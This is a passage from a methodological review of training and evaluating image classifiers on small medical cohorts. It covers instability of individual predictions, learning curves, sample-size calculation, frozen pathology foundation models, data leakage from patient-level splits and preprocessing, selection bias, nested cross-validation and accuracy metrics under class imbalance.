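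Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly-supervised computational pathology*, compared 19 foundation models on 31 tasks, such as predicting a tumour's mutations or a patient's prognosis from the slide. For each task and foundation model, they trained five classifiers by cross-validation, so any two of the five learned from mostly the same patients. They measured agreement between the five with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Average kappa ranged from 0.24 to 0.41 across the foundation models. Some of the disagreement arises because the tasks are difficult, since a model that can barely separate two groups puts many patients close to the threshold.

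Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, express instability as a number of patients. Suppose that a model estimates a patient's risk as p, and that the estimate would have variance V if other teams retrained the model on other samples. The observed share of events among N similar patients would have variance p(1 − p)/N. Setting the two variances equal gives

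N = p(1 − p)/V.

If the predicted risk is 30% and predictions from retrained models have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around it, N is (0.3 × 0.7)/0.1² = 21, so the prediction is as uncertain as a risk estimated from 21 similar patients. If the standard deviation is 5 points, N is 84. The effective number of tiles in a test set is a different quantity with the same name.

Thomassen and colleagues trained five types of model on 23,034 American heart attack patients. The models all had AUCs of 0.82 or 0.83 on patients from other countries, but for many individual patients the estimated risk and effective sample size differed substantially between models. Even a very large cohort may therefore contain few patients like the one a doctor is treating.

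To estimate V, they recommend simulating new outcomes from the fitted model, retraining on them at least 200 times and saving the retrained models. A hospital could then run all of them on each new patient. Retraining is feasible for small image classifiers, since 200 repetitions would take 20 to 57 hours on one graphics card at the training times that Yoo and colleagues reported. Averaging the outputs of several models also makes predictions more stable, and Neidlinger and colleagues obtained higher AUCs when they averaged their five classifiers. Averaging does not correct a bias that every model learned from the same cohort.

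### Learning curves

A learning curve plots performance on new patients against the number of training patients. It usually rises steeply at first and then flattens. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, describe it by a power law,

AUC(n) = α − β/n^γ,

where n is the number of diseased patients in the training set, α is the AUC that the model would approach with unlimited data, and β and γ determine how far below α it starts and how fast it closes the gap. With α = 0.95, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 (invented values), 25 patients give an AUC of 0.85, 100 give 0.90 and 400 give 0.925. Each halving of the remaining gap takes four times as many patients.

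Researchers estimate a learning curve by training on subsets of increasing size and testing every model on the same held-out patients. The curve can mislead if its horizontal axis counts images instead of patients. In a 2020 experiment, researchers trained 231 networks to distinguish colon cancer from normal colon, using between 10 and 1,000 images. All the images came from the same ten slides, five with cancer and five without. At its best, each of three network designs correctly classified about 97% or more of the held-out images from those slides.

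The researchers then tested the networks on 50 images from public websites. One design had a best average accuracy of 98%, with 200 training images, another 92%, with 100, and the third 80%, with 10. All three did worse with 1,000. Internal accuracy explained only 8% of the variation in external accuracy.

The experiment supports its conclusion that a few cases can be enough for an easy task, at least with a good choice of network. The external images were easy because the researchers excluded any on which their three pathologists disagreed. The experiment does not show how performance changes with more patients, because it never used more than ten. The additional images were more views of the same tissue, some overlapping, and gave the networks more opportunity to learn the peculiarities of those ten slides.

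A curve can also be misleading when the test set is tiny. Huang and colleagues had 50 patients with each of three types of brain bleed and 150 controls without bleeding. For each type, they trained networks on 24 combinations, from 20 bleeds and 20 controls up to 50 bleeds and 150 controls. They used five-fold cross-validation, so the test folds shrank along with the training sets. In the smallest combination, each fold had four bleeds and four controls, giving only 16 pairs for calculating the AUC. If the true AUC is 0.7, the Hanley–McNeil standard error for one such fold is about 0.20, and averaging five independent folds would reduce it only to about 0.09.

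The curves were therefore erratic. For bleeding around the brain's surface (subarachnoid haemorrhage), the AUC was high with very few controls, fell as controls were added and rose again beyond 100. For the other two types, it fluctuated sharply below 50 controls and then rose gradually. The AUC exceeded 0.7 for all three types only in the largest combination, with 200 patients. Accuracy was highest with only 20 bleeds, which Huang and colleagues consider an artefact of the small sample. Imbalance is probably part of the reason, since a model that labels every scan normal would be 88% accurate with 20 bleeds and 150 controls.

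The networks were also tested on CQ500, a public collection of brain scans. Accuracy was within 0.1 of the internal result in 38 of the 72 comparisons, more than 0.1 lower in 31, and more than 0.1 higher in 3. These external test sets had at most 10 bleeds and 30 controls, so they were also too small to show which training size was best.

### Calculating the number in advance

A learning curve requires data that a team may not yet have. For models based on a short list of predictors, such as age and blood pressure, statisticians can calculate the minimum sample size beforehand. The old rule of thumb was ten events per predictor, so a model with ten predictors needed 100 patients with the disease. *A general sample size framework* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2025) describes how more specific formulas have replaced it.

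One of these formulas concerns the overall share of patients with the disease, φ. To estimate it to within ±0.05, a study needs (1.96/0.05)² × φ(1 − φ) patients, or 323 if φ is 30%. Another limits overfitting. A regression fitted to too few patients produces predictions that are too extreme, and the shrinkage factor S is the number by which its coefficients would have to be multiplied to correct this. The usual target is 0.9. The number of patients needed is

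n = P / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)],

where P is the number of weights for the predictors and R² measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model should explain. At a prevalence of 30%, this version of R² cannot exceed about 0.71. If the model explains half of that, R² is 0.35, and the formula requires about 20 patients per weight. Ten predictors need about 200 patients, fewer than the 323 required by the first formula. The full calculation includes further requirements and uses the largest result.

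Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model*, reviewed 36 machine-learning studies in cancer published in December 2022, and only one gave a reason for its sample size. Seventeen gave enough information to calculate the regression minimum, and five of them met it. Three more had enough patients to estimate the overall risk precisely but not to limit overfitting. The median shortfall was 302 patients with the event. Tsegaye and colleagues add that machine learning almost certainly needs more patients than regression, so the real shortfall is probably larger. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of sample size*, found that most AI studies across healthcare also give no reason for their sample size.

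The formula does not work for image networks. If each weight in Huang and colleagues' network counted as a predictor, the formula would require about 56 million patients, and nobody trains such networks on that many. The formula assumes a regression without penalties, whereas developers of networks discourage large weights, stop training early and often start from a pretrained network. These methods reduce overfitting by an amount that the number of weights does not reflect. However, image networks may need more patients than a regression because they have to learn which features are useful as well as how much each one counts.

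Riley and colleagues propose simulation as a general way to find the required sample size. The researcher specifies the predictors, a reference model that is treated as the truth and a synthetic population of patients. Software then draws a training set of the proposed size, trains a model on it, applies that model to the whole population and repeats this many times. The proposed size is sufficient if, for example, at least 90% of the models have an AUC within 0.025 of the reference model's. They demonstrate the method with regression and random forests for predicting complications of pre-eclampsia. Applying it to a network that classifies slides would require synthetic slides with a known relationship to the diagnosis, which are much harder to simulate than ages and blood pressures. With a frozen foundation model, the features could serve as the predictors, but the reference model would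 still be a guess.

### What a frozen network leaves to learn

Most of the weights in a pathology classifier now come from pretraining. UNI has about 300 million. If developers freeze them, only the pooling step and the last layer are left to learn. *Can We Simplify Slide-level Fine-tuning of Pathology Foundation Models?* (2025) writes the last layer as

ŷ = Softmax(Ws),

where s is the pooled description of the slide, W holds the weights for each diagnosis and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to one.

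Simple average pooling has no weights to fit, so a classifier using UNI's 1,024 features to separate two diagnoses needs only 1,025 weights. Attention pooling needs many more. A comparison in *CARE* (2026) gives 790,000 for FEATHER, a slide model that uses it. The same comparison includes slide models with more than 80 million weights, such as PRISM, but their developers also pretrained those, PRISM on 587,196 slides.

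Even 1,025 weights can fit 40 patients with shuffled labels, so the smaller number of weights is only part of the explanation. Pretraining also fixes the features before training on the labels begins, so they cannot adapt to chance patterns in the cohort. If the foundation model gives similar features to tissue that looks alike to a pathologist, patients with the same disease lie close together and a very simple rule can separate the diseases. The simplest such rule averages the features of the training examples for each diagnosis and assigns a new example to the nearest average. *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (2023), which introduced UNI, includes tests of this rule with 1 to 32 training slides per diagnosis.

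Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of labelled examples needed when the task is to recognise something visible within a single tile. *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data* (2025) reports results on PCam, a public test of detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. A classifier on the frozen features of a foundation model called Midnight scored 0.900 with ten labelled tiles per class, compared with 0.951 with the standard training set of about 262,000 tiles. For UNI2, another foundation model, the scores were 0.885 and 0.951.

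The most detailed learning curves come from chest X-rays. Nechaev and colleagues trained classifiers for 21 findings, such as rib fractures and fluid around the heart, on 5 to 1,000 positive X-rays, with five normal X-rays for each positive one. They froze four pretrained networks, three chest X-ray foundation models and one ImageNet network, and trained only a last layer. They repeated each experiment ten times, fitted the power law to the results from the smallest training sets, and calculated how many positive cases each network would need for an AUC of 0.90.

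| Finding | ImageNet network | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary fibrosis | 2,545 | 8 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 510 | 15 |
| Rib fractures | over 1 million | 92 |
| Pulmonary hypertension | over 1 million | 1,461 |
| Clavicle fracture | over 1 million | about 172,000 |

For 16 of the 21 findings, the ImageNet network would have needed more than a million positive cases or would never have reached 0.90. XraySigLIP, the strongest of the foundation models, needed fewer than 100 positive cases for 13 of the 20 findings with an estimate. The clavicle fractures show that the benefit depends on whether the pretrained features capture the finding. When they do not, more labels help very little while the network stays frozen.

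The estimates are extrapolations, and some look too optimistic. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the curve for XraySigLIP gives 67 cases, but the measured AUC with all the available training cases was only 0.81, so the estimate was wrong unless there were fewer than 67. Nechaev and colleagues found that the error of their predictions fell quickly up to about 50–100 labelled cases, so a team with 15 or 20 positive patients cannot rely on a fitted curve to estimate how many more to collect.

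Slide-level results in pathology are less impressive. Neidlinger and colleagues trained classifiers on random samples of 300, 150 and 75 patients and tested them on complete cohorts from other hospitals. Performance was fairly stable between 150 and 75 patients, but all the foundation models lost accuracy in a similar way as the training set shrank. They call this a weakness of current models when data are scarce. Pretraining on more slides did not prevent the decline. With full training cohorts, Virchow2, pretrained on 3.1 million slides, had the same average AUC over the 31 tasks (0.71) as CONCH, pretrained on 1.17 million image-caption pairs.

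Performance may be stable between 75 and 150 patients because the model has learned what it needs, or because the task is nearly impossible with the available features. The second explanation may apply to predicting prognosis, for which the best average AUC was 0.63. For rare markers, there are also very few positive patients. About 10% of the colorectal cancers in the training cohort had a BRAF mutation, so at that rate a sample of 75 patients contains seven or eight with the mutation.

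### Rare diseases

Hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma is a benign tumour that combines features of two more common nerve tumours. It can be a sign of an inherited condition, but pathologists often miss it. In *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma*, Hellmann, Anokhin and colleagues (2026) collected 115 tumours, including 29 hybrids, from three German centres. They extracted features with frozen versions of UNI, CONCH and ResNet50 (pretrained on ImageNet), then trained several small classifiers on each set of features. In cross-validation, the best classifiers using UNI features had an AUC of 1.00 and a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across diagnoses) of 0.94–0.97.

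The final test used 17 held-out slides from a different centre and scanner. All 17 were hybrids, so the test could measure sensitivity but not specificity, and a model that labelled every slide a hybrid would have scored 100%. Even if a model classified all 17 correctly, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend down to 80%.

The models also ranked differently on the test than in cross-validation. The best model on the test, with 96% accuracy, used ResNet50 features, which had done worse than UNI's in cross-validation. Among the classifiers that labelled individual tiles, the one with the best cross-validated score got only about 39% of the test slides right and ranked 81st out of 135. The one that did best on the test had ranked 38th out of 108 in cross-validation. Choosing a foundation model and a classifier also requires data, and 115 tumours from a few centres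 were not enough to do it reliably. Hellmann and colleagues warn that some of their models may have overfitted to the cohort and call for tests on independent cohorts.

A foundation model may work better for a rare disease if it was pretrained on similar tissue. General pathology models are pretrained mostly on surgical specimens, with little brain tissue. In *Domain-Specific Foundation Model Improves AI-Based Analysis of Neuropathology*, Verma, Kandoi and colleagues (2025) pretrained NeuroFM on about a billion tiles, 80% of them from 23,144 slides of mostly brain tissue. They then froze it and trained attention classifiers for about 60 tasks, using patients who were not in the pretraining data. They report that NeuroFM outperformed UNI2, Virchow2 and other general models across these tasks.

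Many of the tasks had few patients. The task of grading the spread of amyloid plaques in Alzheimer's disease (the Thal phase) had 1,670 slides but only 134 patients in six classes, an average of 22 per class. The task for one type of frontotemporal dementia had 691 slides from 120 patients. The specialised model needed fewer labelled patients because it was pretrained on a very large number of unlabelled slides, which cannot be collected for a disease seen at only a few hospitals. Neidlinger and colleagues likewise found that foundation models did better on tasks about tissue structure when they were pretrained on more patients (a correlation of 0.73) and more kinds of tissue (0.74).

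Pretrained features remain unreliable for some rare diseases. *ALICE* (2026), a paper on another foundation model, compared three models on rare childhood tumours using a linear classifier. They scored 0.62, 0.43 and 0.63, and the last score had a spread of ±0.21, far larger than the 0.01 difference between the top two.

Another approach is to retrieve similar past cases instead of training a classifier. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) describes a search engine for salivary gland cancers, which have about five new cases per million people a year in Germany. The software compares a new slide's features with those of 137 archived cases in 12 categories and returns the most similar ones for the pathologist to consider. This avoids fitting weights to a few patients, but the archive averages only about 11 cases per category, so it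 may contain nothing that resembles an unusual tumour.

### Fewer patients to train, but just as many to test

Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed for training because the classifier starts with knowledge about images that it would otherwise have to learn from the small cohort. Nechaev and colleagues estimate that a classifier for pulmonary fibrosis needs 8 positive X-rays and 40 normal ones to reach an AUC of 0.90. Pretraining does not show how often the finished classifier is right, so measuring a sensitivity of 0.90 to within ±0.05 still takes about 139 patients with the disease, however many were used for training.

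The public benchmarks that rank foundation models have the same problem. A kidney cancer task in *CARE* has 816 slides, but only 23 are of the chromophobe type. If a model classified 21 of those 23 correctly, its sensitivity would be 91%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 73% to 98%. Boutaj and colleagues used 42 slide-level tasks, averaging 343 slides each. The agreement between tile-level and slide-level rankings of the foundation models fell sooner when they removed the tasks with the largest cohorts than when they removed the easiest or hardest tasks. Small test cohorts make it harder to rank foundation models, as well as to measure how good each one is.

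Pretraining can still help indirectly by leaving more patients for testing. Suppose a team has 60 patients with a rare disease, and a frozen foundation model allows it to train on 20 of them instead of 40. That leaves 40 for the test set instead of 20. With an observed sensitivity of 90%, the Wilson interval narrows from 70–97% to 77–96%.

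## How do data splitting and repeated tuning inflate the internal result?

A confidence interval around a test score accounts for chance in which patients entered the test, but not for data leakage, which can occur when a team splits its images, processes them or chooses which model to report.

### Images of one patient on both sides of the split

Cutting slides into tiles produces thousands of files that look like independent examples, and the easiest way to divide them is at random. Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, give a formula for the consequence. If a patient has k images and each goes into the test set with probability q, the chance that a test image has at least one sibling in the training set is

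1 − q^(k−1).

If images are split at random, with 20% held out for testing and four images per patient, the chance that a test image's patient also has an image in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99%. With 155 tiles per patient, as in Yoo and colleagues' Virginia cohort, it is practically 100%. A random split of tiles therefore tests a model almost entirely on patients from its own training set.

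Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *AI slipping on tiles*, measured how much the method of splitting tiles affects accuracy. They adapted a network pretrained on ImageNet to each of four tasks and trained small classifiers on its features. They did this once with the tiles split at random between the training and test sets, and once with all of a patient's tiles kept in the same set. The table gives one classifier's accuracy on the test tiles.

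| Task | Patients | Tiles split at random | Patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven healthy organs | 83 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Heart failure or not | 209 | 97.8% | 91.5% |
| Benign or malignant breast tumour | 82 | 99.4% | 92.4% |
| Eight types of breast tumour | 82 | 94.0% | 64.4% |

The largest reported inflation was 41%. Healthy organs were so easy to tell apart that leakage could not raise the score. For the eight tumour types, the 64.4% is imprecise because it comes from only about 16 patients, a fifth of the 82. However, cross-validation on the remaining patients gave a similar gap (95.9% against 67.9%), and scoring whole patients instead of tiles still left one (95.0% against 75.2%).

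Bussola and colleagues also gave each patient a random diagnosis and applied it to all of that patient's tiles, so the label was unrelated to the tissue. They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. For benign against malignant tumours, the score was −0.07 when each patient's tiles were all in either the training set or the test set, and 0.35 when tiles were split at random. The classifier could beat guessing only by matching a test tile to training tiles from the same patient and repeating their label.

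The inflation varies greatly between datasets. Ghosh and colleagues studied two public collections of cells from cervical smears and registered their analysis before training any of the models they report. In the first collection, which has about four cells per microscope field, average accuracy was 97.1% when they split the cells at random and 96.2% when they kept all cells from the same field in the same split. In the second, which has about 29 cells of mixed diagnoses per slide, the corresponding figures were 90.5% and 78.4%.

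Such a gap could also arise without leakage, because a random split spreads the training cells over more fields (18% more in the first collection), and more varied training data might produce a better model. To check, Ghosh and colleagues fixed one test set and built training sets with equal numbers of cells and fields that differed only in whether they included other cells from the test fields. Including those cells raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while training on 43% more fields without any leak did not improve it. They did not repeat this experiment on the second collection, so its 12-point gap may have other causes as well.

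They also tested whether heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer, could reveal the leak. The maps placed 21.8% of the influence outside the cell for both leaking and clean models, so a heat map centred on the cell is not evidence that the split was sound. Even the clean models may have benefited from some leakage, because the collections record fields or slides but not patients.

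Leakage also affects simple classifiers trained on frozen features. In *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, Albzour (2026) used 10,661 images of blood cells from 73 people, some with leukaemia. Two such classifiers had AUCs of 0.920 and 0.916 when Albzour split the images at random, and 0.880 and 0.878 when the images were split by patient. Albzour expects a larger gap for networks trained end to end, since they can also adapt their features to individual patients, but did not test this.

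The same patients can also appear in datasets published by different teams, because many pathology datasets draw on the same public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, traced patient identifiers through datasets for models that answer questions about slides. The training data of one dataset, WSI-Bench, contained 83% of the patients in its own test set and between 83% and 100% of those in each of three others. Another dataset kept training and test patients separate, but every hospital in its test set had also supplied training slides. Developers of foundation models rarely publish their pretraining data, so a team that uses one often cannot check whether its test patients were in that data.

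### Copies made before the split

Developers often rotate, flip or recolour training images to make the data more varied, which is called augmentation. This is harmless after the data are split, but doing it before a random split puts altered copies of the same picture on both sides of the split, and a network trained to ignore rotation and colour will treat them as nearly the same image.

The released version of LC25000, a popular set of lung and colon tiles, includes randomly augmented copies of its images, which Batchkala, Li and Rittscher set out to clean up in *Evaluating Histopathology Foundation Models for Few-shot Tissue Clustering*. Splitting the released files at random puts copies of the same tile in both the training and test sets, however careful the rest of the work is.

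### Processing all patients together

Data can also leak when researchers run calculations on the whole cohort before splitting it. This leakage has been measured best in radiomics, which extracts hundreds or thousands of numerical features from medical scans. Radiomics datasets resemble those of a pathology team that trains a small classifier on a foundation model's features.

Normalisation rescales each feature, for example to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a team calculates the average over all patients, the test patients influence it slightly, but it contains almost no information about which of them are ill. *The effect of feature normalization methods in radiomics* compared normalisation before cross-validation with normalisation inside it. The mean difference in AUC was often about 0.001, and the largest was 0.022. By contrast, the review *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches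 the Clinic* cites evidence that harmonisation, which removes differences between scanners or hospitals from the features, can inflate results if researchers do it before the split.

Feature selection inflates the result more because it uses the diagnoses. Suppose a team has 60 patients and 1,024 features, none of them related to the disease. By chance, about 5% of the features, or 51, will have a correlation stronger than 0.25 with the diagnosis. If the team keeps those 51 and then cross-validates a classifier on them, the patients in each test fold have already helped to choose the features. The chosen features therefore correlate with the test patients' diagnoses too, and the classifier scores above chance even though the features contain no real information about the disease.

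*Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection* found that selecting features on all patients before cross-validation inflated AUC by up to 0.15 and accuracy by up to 0.17 in ten radiomics datasets. Datasets with more features per patient were at greater risk. According to *Slice-level vs. volumetric radiomics for molecular subtyping of breast cancer*, about 10–15% of the radiomics studies that rely on cross-validation alone make this mistake. Repeating the selection in every fold, using only that fold's training patients, avoids the bias.

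The largest inflation came from oversampling, which adds copies or synthetic variants of rare-class patients until the classes are balanced. Oversampling before splitting puts copies or variants of test patients into the training set. In *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, Demircioğlu (2024) compared the two orders on 15 datasets and found that oversampling first raised the AUC by up to 0.34. It also produced AUCs of up to 0.90 on random data, where the true AUC is 0.5. The inflation grew by roughly 0.10 for each one-point rise in the ratio of common to rare cases, because a more unbalanced dataset needs more synthetic patients. Undersampling, which discards common-class patients and so creates no copies, changed the AUC by at most 0.04.

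Of 34 radiomics papers from 2023 that dealt with class imbalance, five had very probably oversampled before splitting the data. Demircioğlu also examined an earlier paper which reported that software could detect bone metastases invisible to radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. Its team had also oversampled before splitting. Demircioğlu estimates that the true AUC is perhaps 0.65–0.70, based on extrapolation from the other datasets rather than a reanalysis of the paper's own data.

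### Reporting the best of many attempts

Even when no patient appears in both the training and test sets, a team can inflate its result by trying many models and reporting the best score. Suppose a team tests 50 models on the same 40 patients, and each model has a true accuracy of 75%. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.75 × 0.25/40), or 6.8 percentage points. If the models' errors were unrelated, the best score would average about 2.25 standard deviations above the true accuracy, or about 90%. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller.

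Varoquaux demonstrated the effect on brain scans of one person looking at pictures of faces and places. He swapped the labels in every second scanning session, so the scans could not predict them and the true accuracy was 50%. He then cross-validated almost 50 standard analyses, which differed in the type of classifier, the number of brain locations used and the amount of smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the scores ran from 44% to 52%. The best analysis reached 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. Choosing among analyses was not the only cause of the 71%, because the average score across analyses also shifted noticeably from one subset of sessions to another.

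Training a single network also produces many candidate models. Each pass through the training data, called an epoch, leaves a slightly different set of weights, so 50 epochs give 50 models to choose from. Yoo and colleagues and Bazaga and colleagues kept the epoch that scored best on a set of images and reported that same score. Reporting the highest of many scores inflates the result. Neighbouring epochs give similar models, so the inflation is probably smaller than it would be with 50 unrelated models. Ghosh and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the number of epochs at 20 in advance and scoring only the last.

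Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, measured selection bias on 32 datasets with more than 100 patients each. He used half of each dataset for development and kept the other half for a final test. On the development half, he cross-validated all 72 combinations of three feature-ranking methods, six numbers of features and four types of classifier, not counting the classifiers' own settings. With five folds, the winning combination had an average AUC of 0.754 in cross-validation and 0.662 on the test half. Cross-validation overstated the AUC by about 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the number of folds and how he built the final model.

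Repeating the cross-validation five times with new splits reduced the overstatement from 0.092 to 0.062. Each candidate's score then depends less on how the patients happened to be split, so the highest-scoring candidate is less likely to have won by luck. The overstatement was larger in smaller datasets. It almost disappeared (0.008) in a second set of 110 datasets, which had few features and easier predictions. A pathology dataset with 60 patients and 1,024 features is much closer to the radiomics datasets.

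Reviews can add another round of selection. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Tongue Cancer*, combined 13 studies and, where a study reported several models, took only the best. When they repeated the calculation with each study's worst model, average sensitivity fell from 0.815 to 0.589 and average specificity from 0.838 to 0.746. Some of the worst models really are worse, so the drop doesn't directly measure bias. But only one of the 13 studies tested its model on an independent dataset, so there is little evidence that the best models would also have performed best on new patients. Ten of the studies used scans, ultrasound or photographs instead of pathology.

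### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation separates the patients who help to choose a model from those who measure it. With 60 patients, it could work as follows.

1. Divide the patients into five outer folds of 12, with all of a patient's images in one fold and the diagnoses in similar proportions.
2. Set the first outer fold aside. Divide the other 48 patients into four inner folds of 12, and cross-validate every candidate on them, training on 36 patients and scoring 12 each time.
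3. Take the candidate with the best inner score and retrain it on all 48 patients.
4. Score this model once on the 12 patients set aside in step 2.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 for the other four outer folds and average the five outer scores.

A candidate may score best in the inner folds by luck, but the 12 outer patients played no part in choosing it, so that luck does not inflate its score on them. This holds only if everything that learns from the data happens inside steps 2 and 3. Feature selection, oversampling and the choice of epoch must all start again for each outer fold.

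The method takes a lot of computing time. With 72 candidates, the example requires 5 × (4 × 72 + 1) = 1,445 training runs. At the 6 to 17 minutes that Yoo and colleagues needed for each model, these runs would take between 6 and 17 days on one graphics card. Training only a last layer on frozen features takes far less time.

The five outer folds may select five different models, so the average result describes the whole procedure rather than one particular model. The final model usually comes from running ordinary cross-validation on all 60 patients and retraining the selected model on everyone. When Demircioğlu did this, the nested estimate and the final model's AUC on the untouched half were both 0.662. Estimates from a single held-out set were also nearly unbiased, but they varied more, and holding out patients left fewer for choosing the model.

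Nested cross-validation removes the bias from model selection but adds no patients, so the margin of error in a small cohort is still wide. Like any test set, the outer folds no longer give an unbiased estimate if the team changes the candidate models after seeing the outer score.

### When leakage does not raise the score

Leakage makes a result untrustworthy but does not always inflate it. In *From benchmark to user*, Char, Sayed and colleagues (2026) audited their own prototype for screening photographs and tissue images of the mouth. Its three networks are a router that sorts the uploaded images, a detector that marks six visible conditions such as ulcers and caries in photographs, and a classifier that reads microscope images of tissue.

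The tissue classifier was built from a public collection of 544 images made from 228 originals, with three augmented versions of each of the 158 training images. The team pooled all 544 images and split them again at random, 435 for training and 109 for validation. Ghosh and colleagues' formula predicts that about 91 of the 109 validation images would share an original with a training image, and the audit found 96. The team also used these 109 images to choose the final version of the network.

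The labels were a separate problem. An image counted as positive if annotators had marked any of three abnormalities of the cell nuclei, which made 526 images positive and 18 negative. All 544 file names describe oral cancer, so a negative label did not mean healthy tissue. The network classified all 109 validation images as positive. Since only four were negative, its accuracy was 96.3%. Leakage did not produce that accuracy, because always answering "positive" would have given the same score. Leakage may have affected the AUC of 0.83, since the source images of all four negatives were in the training set. With so few negatives, the AUC was imprecise anyway, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.97.

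The photograph detector had 7,000 training and 1,500 test images. Char and colleagues compared every test image with every training image, including mirrored and rotated versions, and found that 259 of the 1,500 (17.3%) had a near-duplicate in training. They scored the detector by mean average precision, a measure between 0 and 1 of how well its boxes match the annotators' boxes. Removing the 259 duplicates changed the score from 0.771 to 0.772, with a 95% interval for the change from −0.012 to +0.014. They also removed 259 other images with similar contents, repeating this 10,000 times, and the score often changed by more.

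One possible reason is that the labels were inconsistent. Only 57 of the 259 pairs had identical labels on both copies, so a detector that had memorised a training photograph would often be marked wrong on the test copy. Consistent with this, when a test photograph had the same orientation as its training copy, or was its left–right mirror image, the detector's boxes matched the training copy's labels better than the test photograph's own. But in other orientations the pattern reversed, and Char and colleagues could not explain why.

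Other faults mattered more than the duplicates. Updating the evaluation software changed the score by 0.004, four times as much as removing the duplicates, although every prediction was identical. On the benchmark, the detector had a recall (sensitivity) of 0.91 for individual ulcers. In the complete application, however, the router rejected about half of the photographs with ulcers as invalid, so only 36% of the photographs with ulcers were reported as having them. A programming error also attached the wrong name to 73% of the findings shown to users. Tests of the detector alone could not reveal either problem.

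In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the most widely used public collection of brain scans. Of the test images, 28.8% had a near-duplicate in the training set, but removing them changed the balanced accuracy of nine networks by less than 0.01 on average. Other leaks remained. Of the test images traceable to a patient, 95.5% came from someone who also had images in the training set. The researchers also trained a simple classifier only on properties of the image files, such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings. It distinguished scans with tumours from those without at a balanced accuracy of 0.96, because the collection combines several sources with different shares of tumours.

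Deleting duplicates from a test set shows only how the same trained model performs on the remaining images. Measuring how much leakage raised the score requires retraining the model on a clean split, as Bussola and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues did. Char and colleagues did not retrain their detector, so its score without the leak is unknown.

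## What do accuracy and other scores hide when one diagnosis is rare?

A classifier that gives every patient the most common diagnosis has an accuracy equal to that diagnosis's share of the test set. This accuracy is called the majority-class baseline, and it is why the oral-tissue network that called every image positive reached 96.3%.

The baseline, here the accuracy from calling every image malignant, can differ between two tests of the same model. In the pleural-fluid study, López-Córdova and colleagues had 194 malignant and 194 benign images in their local test set, so the baseline was 50%. Their external set had 533 malignant and 160 benign images, so the baseline was 77%. They trained three networks in three ways each, and the nine resulting models had accuracies of 88% to 95% locally and 72% to 90% externally, where four were below the baseline. Their final model, which averages two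 networks, made about 15 errors locally, compared with 194 for the baseline, and 72 externally, compared with 160.

A network that scores below the baseline may still be useful. One of the four networks classified 504 of the 693 images correctly (72.7%). If all 189 errors were malignant images called benign, its sensitivity was 65% and its specificity 100%. If it called all 160 benign images malignant and also missed 29 malignant ones, its sensitivity was 95% and its specificity zero. The study reports only accuracy for the external images, which is compatible with both cases.

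### Scores at a single threshold

The table shows four hypothetical results, each from 100 patients. In the first three columns, 10 patients have the disease. The second and third models each wrongly flag 9 of the 90 healthy patients. The last column applies the second model's sensitivity (80%) and specificity (90%) to 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients.

| Score | Everyone called healthy | 8 of 10 found | 7 of 10 found | 40 of 50 found |
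|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% | 88% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| Positive predictive value | none flagged | 47% | 44% | 89% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 by convention | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

By accuracy, the best of the four is the model that never finds a patient with the disease.

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that gives everyone the same diagnosis scores 50% whatever the mix of patients. Because it does not depend on prevalence, it is 85% in both the second and last columns, although the share of flagged patients who are ill differs greatly. It also gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, but Van Calster and colleagues consider the two almost never equally important in medicine. One more missed patient lowers balanced accuracy by 5 points when ten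 patients have the disease and by 10 points when five do, while one more false alarm among 90 healthy patients lowers it by about half a point.

Macro-F1 is most useful when there are many diagnoses. Sulley and Tranesh (2026), in *An interpretable deep learning framework for multiclass bone marrow cytomorphology classification*, trained three networks to sort images of bone marrow cells into 21 types, some much rarer than others. Their main network had an accuracy of 87.6% but a macro-F1 of only 0.712, because it did worse on some types than its accuracy suggests. It had the highest accuracy of the three and the lowest macro-F1. Its weighted F1, which averages the classes in proportion to their size, was 0.875. This was almost the same as its accuracy and did not reflect the weaker results on rare types.

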